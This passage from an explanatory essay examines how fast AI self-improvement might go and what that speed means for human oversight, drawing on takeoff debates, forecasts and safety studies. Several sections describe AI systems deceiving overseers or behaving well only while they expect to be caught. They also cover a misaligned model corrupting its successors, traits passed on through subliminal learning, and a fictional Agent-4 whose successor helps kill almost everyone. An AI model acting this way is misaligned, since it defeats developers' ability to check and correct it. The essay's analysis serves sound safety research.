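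None of these explanations accounts for all the evidence. Together, they make a speed-up of somewhat under twofold at Anthropic more plausible than one well above that. The sevenfold figure for OpenAI's loss is still a sign of faster pretraining, but how much faster is uncertain.

### One-off gain or compounding

Researchers disagreed about compounding before any of these measurements existed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were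 more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

The interviewers invited 182 people. They had found many of the 25 who took part through papers on self-improvement or personal recommendations, so the sample probably overstates how worried the field was. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to reserve more of their best research systems for internal use. The reason, discussed in ten interviews, is that chips serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. If companies do this, public models will lag further behind actual progress and become a poorer measure of it. This is already a problem in the dispute over Mythos.

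METR's assessment changed some forecasts sharply. The most bullish of Lifland and colleagues had given even odds that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Other forecasts changed less. In a November debate hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

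If AI has given Anthropic a one-off speed-up, the new slope should hold steady or slowly fall back, whereas it should keep rising if the gains compound. Scores in METR's graph have recently climbed about 29 points a year, up from about 15. A rate of 40 next year would look like compounding, but it is already within METR's margin of error for the past year, which is about 23 to 43. It could take several more models to tell the difference.

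Even a clear trend would be ambiguous. By Cotra's third step, AI would have to help more each year just to keep the slope at 29, because ideas get harder to find, so the feedback could still be growing even if the slope stayed steady. A rising slope would not show that the loop amplifies itself, because, as Burtsev argues, more chips and staff can speed up progress without strengthening the loop.

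People could learn more from the timing of progress. If AI drives the acceleration, each new model should speed up research some time after staff begin to use it, and the models they build with it should then arrive sooner or improve by more. A jump that comes before a new model could have affected anyone's work must have another cause. To rule out compute as the cause, companies would also have to publish how much of it they use for training and experiments. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how much of its research is done by AI and how it allocates its compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

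A company could test the feedback more directly by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and the others the previous one. Developers who refuse to work without AI might accept an older model. The difference in how much the two groups improve the next system would show what one generation of AI adds to the next. If that difference grew with each generation while the teams' computing power stayed the same, the gains would be compounding.

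## How the speed of improvement affects what people can check and correct

If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, people have about half as long to deal with each step of progress. How much control they lose depends on what they need the time for, which may be responding to a problem, learning from weaker systems, finishing safety research, or checking a new model before it helps build the next one. Some dangers that people blame on speed would remain even if progress were slow.

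### Response time

Response time is the time people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. The table shows how much an AI's capability would grow in that time. The figures are illustrative calculations, not forecasts.

| Capability doubles every | Growth in a one-month response | Growth in a six-month response | Growth in a two-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06-fold | 1.4-fold | 4-fold |
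| 6 months | 1.1-fold | 2-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 4-fold | 256-fold |
| 1 month | 2-fold | 64-fold | 17 million-fold |

In the time people take to respond, the AI's capability grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the response time divided by the doubling time. If progress becomes twice as fast and people also respond twice as fast, this factor stays the same.

An AI's growth in capability while people are responding to a concern weakens their control if it makes the response fail. Suppose a safeguard works on any AI up to ten times as capable as the one that first caused concern. Reaching that limit takes about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 months if capability doubles every two months and five months if it doubles every month and a half. People who need six months to respond would be in time at the slower rate but too late at the faster one. A fairly small increase in the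 rate of improvement can therefore make the safeguard fail.

An engineer can stop a training run in minutes, while a legislature may need two years to pass a law. If capability doubles every 12 months, it hardly changes while the engineer acts, but it grows fourfold before the law passes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that people already take years to understand a new technology and decide how to respond, and they may not get faster as AI does. Workers, for example, could lose their jobs faster than they can retrain. Anthropic gives the example of elections, which a country can't hold sooner than its constitution allows.

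Outsiders may also notice problems late. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and that recent incidents involved models the public could not yet use. Rules that apply only at public release don't cover these models while companies are using them to help build their successors.

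People can shorten their response time by making decisions in advance. If they need two months to notice a problem, three to decide and one to act, an agreed plan could cut the total from six months to three. If capability doubled every month, it would grow 8-fold in that time instead of 64-fold. AI forecasting tools could also give earlier warning, and visible rapid progress might push governments to act sooner. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that governments in a hurry may pass restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable.

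### Fewer lessons from weaker systems

People can learn from the failures of AI systems that are not yet capable enough to do irreversible harm. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, as evidence that AI agents sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend. Ord worries that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm moderately powerful systems cause.

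Suppose AI becomes about 1,000 times as capable. People can study nine intermediate systems if each release doubles capability, but only one if each release improves it 32-fold.

Faster progress forces a choice between larger jumps in capability from one model to the next and less time to study each model. If capability doubles every month, a company that releases a model every six months makes a 64-fold jump each time, and people miss the intermediate systems. Monthly releases would keep the jumps twofold, but people would have only a month to study each model before the next arrived. Larger jumps also make each decision to train a new model riskier, because the developers know less about what they will get.

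Intermediate systems can teach developers about stronger ones only if both fail in similar ways. An AI may behave well only because its developers would catch it deceiving them, in which case its good record would give false reassurance about stronger systems. For other kinds of failure, a company could train intermediate models to study them without releasing them. That would recover some of the lost lessons, but it would use computing power and time that the company could spend on its next product.

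### Whether safety research keeps up

Faster AI research need not weaken control if safety work speeds up equally. Ord thinks self-improvement would probably speed up capabilities development more than it would speed up technical safety research, discussion within companies, or society's efforts to understand what is happening.

For example, suppose a dangerous capability is 36 months away at today's pace, and researchers need 24 months to develop a defence against it. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the defence arrives after 2.4 months and the danger after 3.6. The defence still comes first, but by about five weeks instead of a year. If safety research becomes only five times as fast, the defence takes 4.8 months and arrives too late. In this example, safety research needs at least two thirds of the speed-up that capability research gets.

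*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Forethought, 2025) argues that people can influence whether a protective tool comes into use before the danger it is meant to counter. When AI is progressing rapidly, even a small speed-up could put the tool first. Safety researchers in the example would need to save only about five weeks to regain the lead.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting data to train AI for safety work, building tests that grade the results, and persuading companies to give this work computing power early. If AI does most of the research, whoever allocates the computing power largely decides which fields advance fastest. A single organisation can often speed up a protective tool, but delaying a dangerous one may require others to agree. They think automating safety work early could turn AI safety from a problem nobody can solve in time into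 one that mainly requires enough computing power.

That hope depends on researchers being able to tell whether AI is becoming safer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Anthropic's automated safety research fits this concern, because the method that scored well did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. If a score is a poor guide to safety, a million AI researchers could raise the score without making AI safer.

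Companies also have to choose to use AI's labour in this way. Automating routine work could free human researchers to spend more time on oversight or on making models more capable. Some safety tools might also speed up AI progress in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses this worry and gives automated negotiation as an example of an application with little connection to core AI progress. A tool for understanding how neural networks work could be harder to separate from that progress, because capability researchers might use it too.

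### Errors passed to successors

An AI that helps build its successor may pass on its faults. Suppose each generation has a 98% chance of keeping the behaviour its developers intended, failures are independent, and nobody repairs them. The intended behaviour then has an 82% chance of surviving ten generations and a 36% chance of surviving 50.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the same argument about a more reliable technique. According to The Decoder, he calculated that a technique with 99.9% accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research without any human involvement will happen by the end of 2028.

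In this calculation, the chance of intended behaviour falls with each generation. After 50 generations it is 36%, whether they took 50 years or 50 weeks. Speed matters because it leaves reviewers less time to check each generation. If they catch and repair nine out of ten failures before developers build the next model, the chance of intended behaviour after 50 generations rises to 90%. If a faster schedule means they catch and repair only half, it is about 60%.

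If an AI improves in larger steps, people have fewer generations to learn from, but there are also fewer chances to pass on an error. An AI that doubles in capability each generation needs ten generations to become about 1,000 times as capable, while one that improves 32-fold needs only two. If each generation has a 98% chance of keeping the intended behaviour, the chance of keeping it throughout is 82% over ten generations and 96% over two. But a larger step is probably more likely to go wrong, so the real advantage would be smaller and might disappear.

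Later generations might also correct a fault they inherit. If each had a 20% chance of doing so, the chance of intended behaviour would settle at about 91%. People can make such corrections while they control the training data and the tests. If a misaligned AI (one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended) controls the data and tests instead, it might prevent the corrections. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in today's models could become more common and less well understood as models build their successors.

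Real errors may also build up in one direction instead of occurring at random. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained language models on their own answers. In one version, a model answered a request with a short remark attached, such as "Excellent". The researchers then trained it to give similar answers without the remark, and the updated model produced the next answers.

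The 20 training requests were harmful, but the models at first refused them or answered safely. After many rounds, the model Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the unsafe requests in a separate test, up from 31%. Its performance on mathematics and following instructions stayed intact, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change. Harmful compliance did not increase when the remark was "Do not help with my request". Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that a harmless remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that repeated training amplifies the change.

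The effect was stronger in larger models. Compliance rose by 64 percentage points in a model with 32 billion weights, but fell in one with 0.6 billion. A developer who went straight from the smallest model to the largest would have wrongly expected compliance to fall, which is one reason to study the sizes in between.

This training was not meant to make the models more capable, so it does not show that self-improvement would erode safety in the same way. The researchers also picked a highly misaligned version from each run that had not begun to produce nonsense. Harmless requests caused the problem when the researchers specially selected them, but not when they were chosen at random.

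A test for harmful compliance after every round would have revealed the change. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard, with thresholds for how far a system may drift from its intended goals as it improves itself. The test also has to stay reliable. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if developers revise an AI evaluator using outputs it has already selected, they may reinforce its blind spots. People also have to recheck earlier safety guarantees if an AI revises the process that selects its successors, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Researchers have proved some results about when a self-modifying agent keeps its goals, but only for idealised agents under particular conditions.

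Ord raises the worse possibility that a single misaligned AI deliberately corrupts all later ones. Salib argued that an AI could not easily copy its goals into a successor because it cannot interpret its own weights. Subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, might offer a way around this obstacle. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the original discovery by Cloud and colleagues. In one example, researchers prompted a model to be obsessed with cats and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed the same obsession.

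*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If that is correct, the effect may be weak or absent when a company trains a whole new model. An obsession with cats is also much simpler than a plan to mislead developers. A company could reduce the risk by using an unrelated model to produce some of the training data, and by keeping older models so it can go back to one it trusts. Going back could still be expensive. Bodkin and colleagues note that removing a flaw from a trained model requires retraining, and that some flaws may not be detectable.

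### How much people delegate

Even if AI improves slowly, people may lose control by handing over too much of the work. According to Chan and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In such work, Claude completes most of a task from a broad request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the work.

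They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces anything too difficult for experts to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Faster work can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments to review each week. Delegating work to AI can widen it even if the amount of work stays the same, because researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library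 understood it less well and became worse at debugging.

AI could also narrow the gap. It leaves detailed logs, people can monitor it continuously, which they could not do with a colleague, and better models may make fewer mistakes. However, UK AISI's findings from December 2026 indicate that visible reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight.

Slower progress gives reviewers more time, but that helps only if they use it. If a company's staff approve changes without reading them, doubling the time between versions will not improve their understanding.

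### A head start becomes a larger gap

If two companies follow the same curve three months apart, the gap in capability between their AIs depends on how steep the curve is. The leader's AI is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every 12 months, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. The leader may also extend its three-month lead if it uses its better AI to speed up its own research.

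A larger gap in AI capability makes it harder for outsiders to check what the leader is doing. A government or rival company with much weaker AI may be unable to examine the leader's systems or resist their misuse. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues warn that a modest lead could become decisive and erode checks and balances within and between countries. Even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict.

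The feedback loop that drives progress also affects how concentrated the advantage becomes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company. If progress also depended on designing and manufacturing better chips, more countries and industries would share that power.

Rivals can catch up by adopting the leader's discoveries, or if the leader reaches a ceiling. A rival following the same curve three months behind catches up three months after the leader stops improving, but the leader may already have used its advantage by then. The leader could instead use its lead for safety, pausing for three months to check its AI before the rival caught up. It could do this however steep the curve was, provided it knew how far ahead it was.

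### A steep tool and a flat seed AI

The slope of improvement determines how much capability grows while people respond to a problem, how many lessons they can learn as the AI improves, and how large a head start becomes. The level of capability determines how much harm a missed problem can do and whether people can still stop the AI. How much people delegate to the AI affects how well they understand the work and how easily a fault reaches the next generation. For safety research, the slope matters less than how fast that research moves relative to capability research.

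The table compares two imaginary systems. One is a tool, and people examine and approve every new version of it. The other is a seed AI that revises itself every day without asking for approval.

| | Steep tool | Flat seed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles every | Month | Two years |
| Growth in a six-month response | 64-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Leader's advantage from a three-month head start | 8-fold | 1.1-fold |
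| New versions per year | 12 | 365 |
| Who approves each version | People | The AI |

The tool leaves people far less time to respond than the seed AI does, but its faults may be less likely to reach later versions. Suppose each new version of the tool has a 98% chance of keeping the intended behaviour, and reviewers repair nine out of ten failures. The behaviour then has about a 98% chance of surviving the year. The seed AI makes much smaller changes, so suppose each one has a 99.9% chance of keeping the intended behaviour. If nobody checks the changes, the behaviour has a 69% chance of surviving one year and a 16% chance of surviving five, during which the seed AI's capability grows less than sixfold.

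The danger also depends on where each system starts. If the tool starts at one hundredth of the dangerous level of capability, it gets there in less than seven months, while a seed AI that starts at half that level takes two years. If the seed AI starts above the dangerous level, slow improvement gives people no protection.

The tool's advantage depends on its reviewers, who have one month to understand a system twice as capable as the last. If they fall behind and approve versions they haven't examined, the tool's faults can accumulate as the seed AI's do, while its capability still doubles every month.

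## The dispute over whether a slower takeoff is safer

A slower takeoff would give companies and governments more time. People have argued since 2008 about whether these institutions would use it well, and whether the worst dangers depend on speed at all. Some of the disagreement is only about words, because "slow takeoff" means decades to one author and a few years to another.

### One machine or a whole economy

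In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which also covers their in-person debate in June 2011 and Hanson's return to the subject in 2014.

Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to start improving itself and, within weeks or even hours, far surpass everyone else. Nobody outside the project would have time to react, and there would be no second attempt if it went wrong. He concluded that the builders had to work out how to give the AI safe goals before they switched it on.

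Hanson replied with an imaginary start-up called UberTool, whose tools would help improve its other tools. He doubted that such a firm could outgrow the rest of the economy, because it would still depend on other people's improvements. He cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory in the 1960s used its own inventions to invent more. The laboratory did important work but never got far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better tools left the researchers' brains unchanged.

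Hanson thought an AI's ability would come from a huge number of small innovations, which firms would buy, sell and copy. Advanced AIs would then have many rivals of similar strength, and ordinary institutions such as property and contract law could adapt to them. Drexler's model of many AI services has a similar structure.

Farming and then industry had each made the economy grow much faster, and Hanson thought another such change might make it double within weeks. Both men therefore took the possibility of very steep growth seriously, but they disagreed about whether one project or a whole economy would produce it.

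The AI industry of 2026 has features of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's scenarios. Several leading companies learn from each other's research, as Hanson expected. But each also uses unreleased models to help build their successors, which is closer to the self-improvement loop Yudkowsky described.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence*, which also contains the rate equation, Bostrom divided takeoffs by how long they last. The table gives his time ranges, as AI Impacts lists them, and the response he thought each would allow.

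| Takeoff | Length | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in turn, train new experts, negotiate treaties and build ways to enforce them |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and security systems, with little time to create new ones |
| Fast | Minutes to days | Carry out simple actions that they had planned in advance |

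Early preparations would matter little in a slow takeoff, because people would find better solutions along the way, but almost everything would depend on them in a fast one. Bostrom considered a slow takeoff unlikely.

Most of the forecasts of a software intelligence explosion described earlier fall in his moderate range. Suppose a takeoff lasts two years and a system for verifying an international treaty takes four years to build. The system will be ready before the takeoff ends only if people begin building it at least two years before the takeoff starts.

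### Christiano's economic definition

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, defined takeoff by its effect on the economy in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, output would take more than 20 years to double.

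Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If output grew by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years and then doubled in the fifth, the takeoff would be slow, because output would have grown 2.4-fold in the first four years. If it grew by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% before doubling, the takeoff would be fast, because output would have grown only 1.94-fold. Governments would have almost the same time to respond in both cases. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

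Christiano argued that slightly less capable systems would come before an extremely capable AI. These systems would be very useful, so companies would deploy them and the economy would grow faster. The extremely capable AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, with only a small lead over the next best system.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to smooth progress, since human and chimpanzee brains are similar but only humans build power stations. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for being useful. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

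He thought a slow takeoff would make AI's importance obvious long before a catastrophe. Researchers could test safety methods on real systems, and governments would have time to understand what was happening. But he warned that all this would take only a few years, and that people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the forum discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a later comment that appears to be his raises the figure from 30% to 40–50%. The comment assigns almost all of that probability to cases near the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, and puts the chance of extremely abrupt scenarios below 10%.

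### Whether weaker systems give a warning

Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that a slightly weaker system always comes first but denied that it must have nearly as large an effect. He noted that Fermi's reactor had been almost critical an hour before it went critical. He also said he knew of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached 10% of Amazon's market value.

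His most important example for control concerns deception. Suppose an AI can hide 95% of what its actions mean. If it expects its operators to notice the rest, it has a reason to behave well. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason, so a small gain in the ability to deceive changes its behaviour completely.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people would see the danger coming in economic data. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients get it hardly any sooner, because trials and approvals take most of the time. He expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

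Even a clear warning might achieve little. Yudkowsky pointed out that during the Covid pandemic, rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough vaccine for themselves, and regulators kept to their usual pace.

These examples show that Christiano's inference can fail, but not that it will fail for AI. Models already write most of Anthropic's code, so AI can be very useful before it can replace human researchers. The concern about deception remains, because a useful AI could still change its behaviour once it stopped expecting to be caught.

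### A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

Even if progress is gradual, one project might get far enough ahead to take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

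He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country at the time could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best naval fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If history ran 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years might have the same effect as a 30-year lead once did.

Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep secrets more easily than an entire economy, because it has fewer people and needs secrecy for only a few years. Leaks also do not necessarily become more frequent when research speeds up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

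Kokotajlo later found that in this argument he had mistaken a lead in secret ideas for a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 ideas a year. The project is a year ahead. If the rivals start finding 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need ten times as many secret ideas.

The mistake weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. A project's power might depend on how many ideas it has that others lack, in which case a shorter lead in time could be just as dangerous. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the most important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

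### More developers

A slow takeoff also gives competitors time to catch up. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that it would allow more safety research projects that each build on the last, but would probably also lead to many competing AIs. They were unsure whether this would be good overall.

More developers make it more likely that at least one will make a serious mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 40%. Competition could also raise each developer's risk, since a developer that spends longer on safety may lose customers to one that does not.

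But each mistake might do less damage. In a world with ten similar AIs, the other nine could help contain the one that failed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that such a world depends less on any single AI staying trustworthy and might preserve something like the existing balance of power. This protection would be weak if all ten AIs had the same fault, for example because their developers had used similar data and training methods.

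The forum essay *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, though it is not clearly safer in every respect. People can study weaker systems first, but they may also accept a long series of small changes without examining any closely.

### Losing influence without a sudden jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI seizing power. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, each company or government agency has a reason to replace them, and those that refuse may lose out to rivals.

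People would then have less power to object. A strike puts little pressure on a company that does not need its workers, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to ordinary taxpayers. These effects reinforce each other, because companies that grow rich from AI can influence the laws and media that voters would need to reverse the change.

Suppose taxes on people's work provide 60% of a government's revenue, and this share falls by two percentage points a year. It would reach zero in 30 years, with no obvious emergency in any single year. A slower fall gives people more time to pass protective laws, but it also erodes their power to pass them, so they need to act early.

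Countries with large oil revenues offer a partial precedent. Many of their governments are less accountable to citizens than governments that depend on taxes, but Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained a democracy. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on which institutions exist before the money arrives.

The argument by Kulveit and his co-authors also applies to AI that does not improve itself. A tool that people improved slowly could have the same effect once it could replace most workers, even if people had carefully checked every version.

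### Whether delay stores up a steeper rise

Slowing down could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up. Bostrom called this a hardware overhang. OpenAI similarly suggested in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that takeoff would probably be slower if AGI arrived sooner, because less unused computing power would have built up.

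At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the world's stock of AI chips would be almost 11 times as large after two years. Suppose companies stopped increasing the size of their training runs for those two years and then used the extra chips all at once. The table shows the computing power used in the largest runs, assuming it normally grows with the stock.

| Time | No pause | Two-year pause, chip growth unchanged | Two-year pause, chip growth slows to 1.5-fold |
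|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2, just before the pause ends | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2, just after the pause ends | 11 | 11 | 2.3 |

If chip growth is unchanged, companies gain two years to prepare but lose the intermediate models they could have learned from. The pause does not make the largest runs bigger than they would have been without it. If the pause reduces demand for chips, as in the last column, the sudden rise is smaller. Companies would probably need some time to make full use of the extra chips.

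The same argument applies to algorithms. If researchers keep finding improvements during a pause but do not use them in large training runs, the improvements could all take effect at once when those runs resume. How abruptly capabilities rise afterward therefore depends on what the pause covers.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, makes the outcome depend on a decision about whether to slow down. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research during 2027. With a Chinese rival only months behind, it then finds evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned.

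In one ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. That successor eventually helps to kill almost everyone. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to weaker models whose written reasoning people can follow. It then develops safer models and still reaches superintelligence in 2028. AI 2027 does not recommend the second ending as a plan, and describes that ending's assumptions about solving alignment as optimistic.

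The short delay would have achieved little on its own. If OpenBrain had waited a few months and then carried on with Agent-4, it would still have had a misaligned AI building the next one. People regain control because they use the delay to replace Agent-4 with models they can understand. That looks harder in late 2026, because the UK AI Security Institute has found that visible reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight.

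Lifland and Kokotajlo have since revised their dates in both directions. In February, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July put the pace at about 75%.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

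After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply. They calculate that AI is speeding up progress as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and call for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown.

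AI can lag behind the scenario's measurable predictions and still be ahead of the scenario in speeding up research, because these are different quantities. If both findings are right, AI may help research more at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed. A company might then face OpenBrain's decision while its AI is still weak in many other areas.

### How each side reads 2026

Christiano, the best-known advocate of the gradual view, has become much more worried. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at around 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

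Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that METR's finding and hundreds of new mathematical results helped change Christiano's mind. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen, wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now. If they waited until the middle of an intelligence explosion to stop, he argues, someone could steal their methods and carry on without them. He thinks slowing down is safer only if a company can keep its research secure.

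His new forecast fits poorly with his original definition. World output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by the definition he proposed in 2018.

AI's uneven progress also counts partly against his essay. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that models can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but cannot yet run a medium-sized internet business. If AI research is more like mathematics than like business, AI could speed up its own development before it transforms the economy. People would then see fewer of the large economic changes that Christiano expected to alert them.

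Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known real-world harm. This fits Christiano's prediction that weaker systems would reveal problems first. It is less clear whether the incidents also support his hope that people would respond, because many researchers are calling for a slowdown while companies continue to race.

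Yudkowsky no longer bases his case on a sudden takeoff. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* argues that the speed of takeoff affects how soon people must act but not the outcome. On this view, the faster progress of 2026 makes the danger more urgent, but slower progress would not make building superintelligence acceptable.

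Others are less sure that an explosion is close. In his debate with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, Erdil said there was too little evidence that better software alone could produce ten years of progress in about six months. He thinks it is too early to pause, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 below 50%. He argues that a good plan has to work whether this happens in 2027 or later.

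### What would remain if everyone knew the slope

If everyone knew that AI capability would double every six months for the next five years, Kokotajlo and Erdil would have much less to disagree about, because their main dispute is over whether software can drive a very fast rise. People would also know how often to reassess the risks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. With a doubling every six months, capability would grow fourfold between annual assessments.

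The overall slope of AI progress would not settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because one company or hundreds could produce the same curve. To judge whether a single project could gain a decisive advantage, people would also need to know how far apart the leading projects were and how quickly ideas spread between them.

It also would not show whether weaker systems give reliable warnings. Developers need evidence of how AIs behave when the AIs believe nobody can catch them, and a steady rise in capability does not provide it. Christiano and Yudkowsky could also agree on how much time was left and still disagree about whether governments would use it.

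Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how well far more powerful AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. That disagreement would also remain, since AIs with very different goals can reach the same level of ability. And people could still gradually lose influence, as Kulveit and his co-authors describe, even if the AIs did exactly what their owners asked.

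## Ways to slow or limit self-improvement

Proposals to slow self-improvement focus on different parts of the loop. Some would restrict what kind of AI companies build. Others would allow any design but limit how fast it improves, or require companies to respond when progress reaches a warning level. A limit slows progress only if someone can check whether developers are complying.

### Restricting the design

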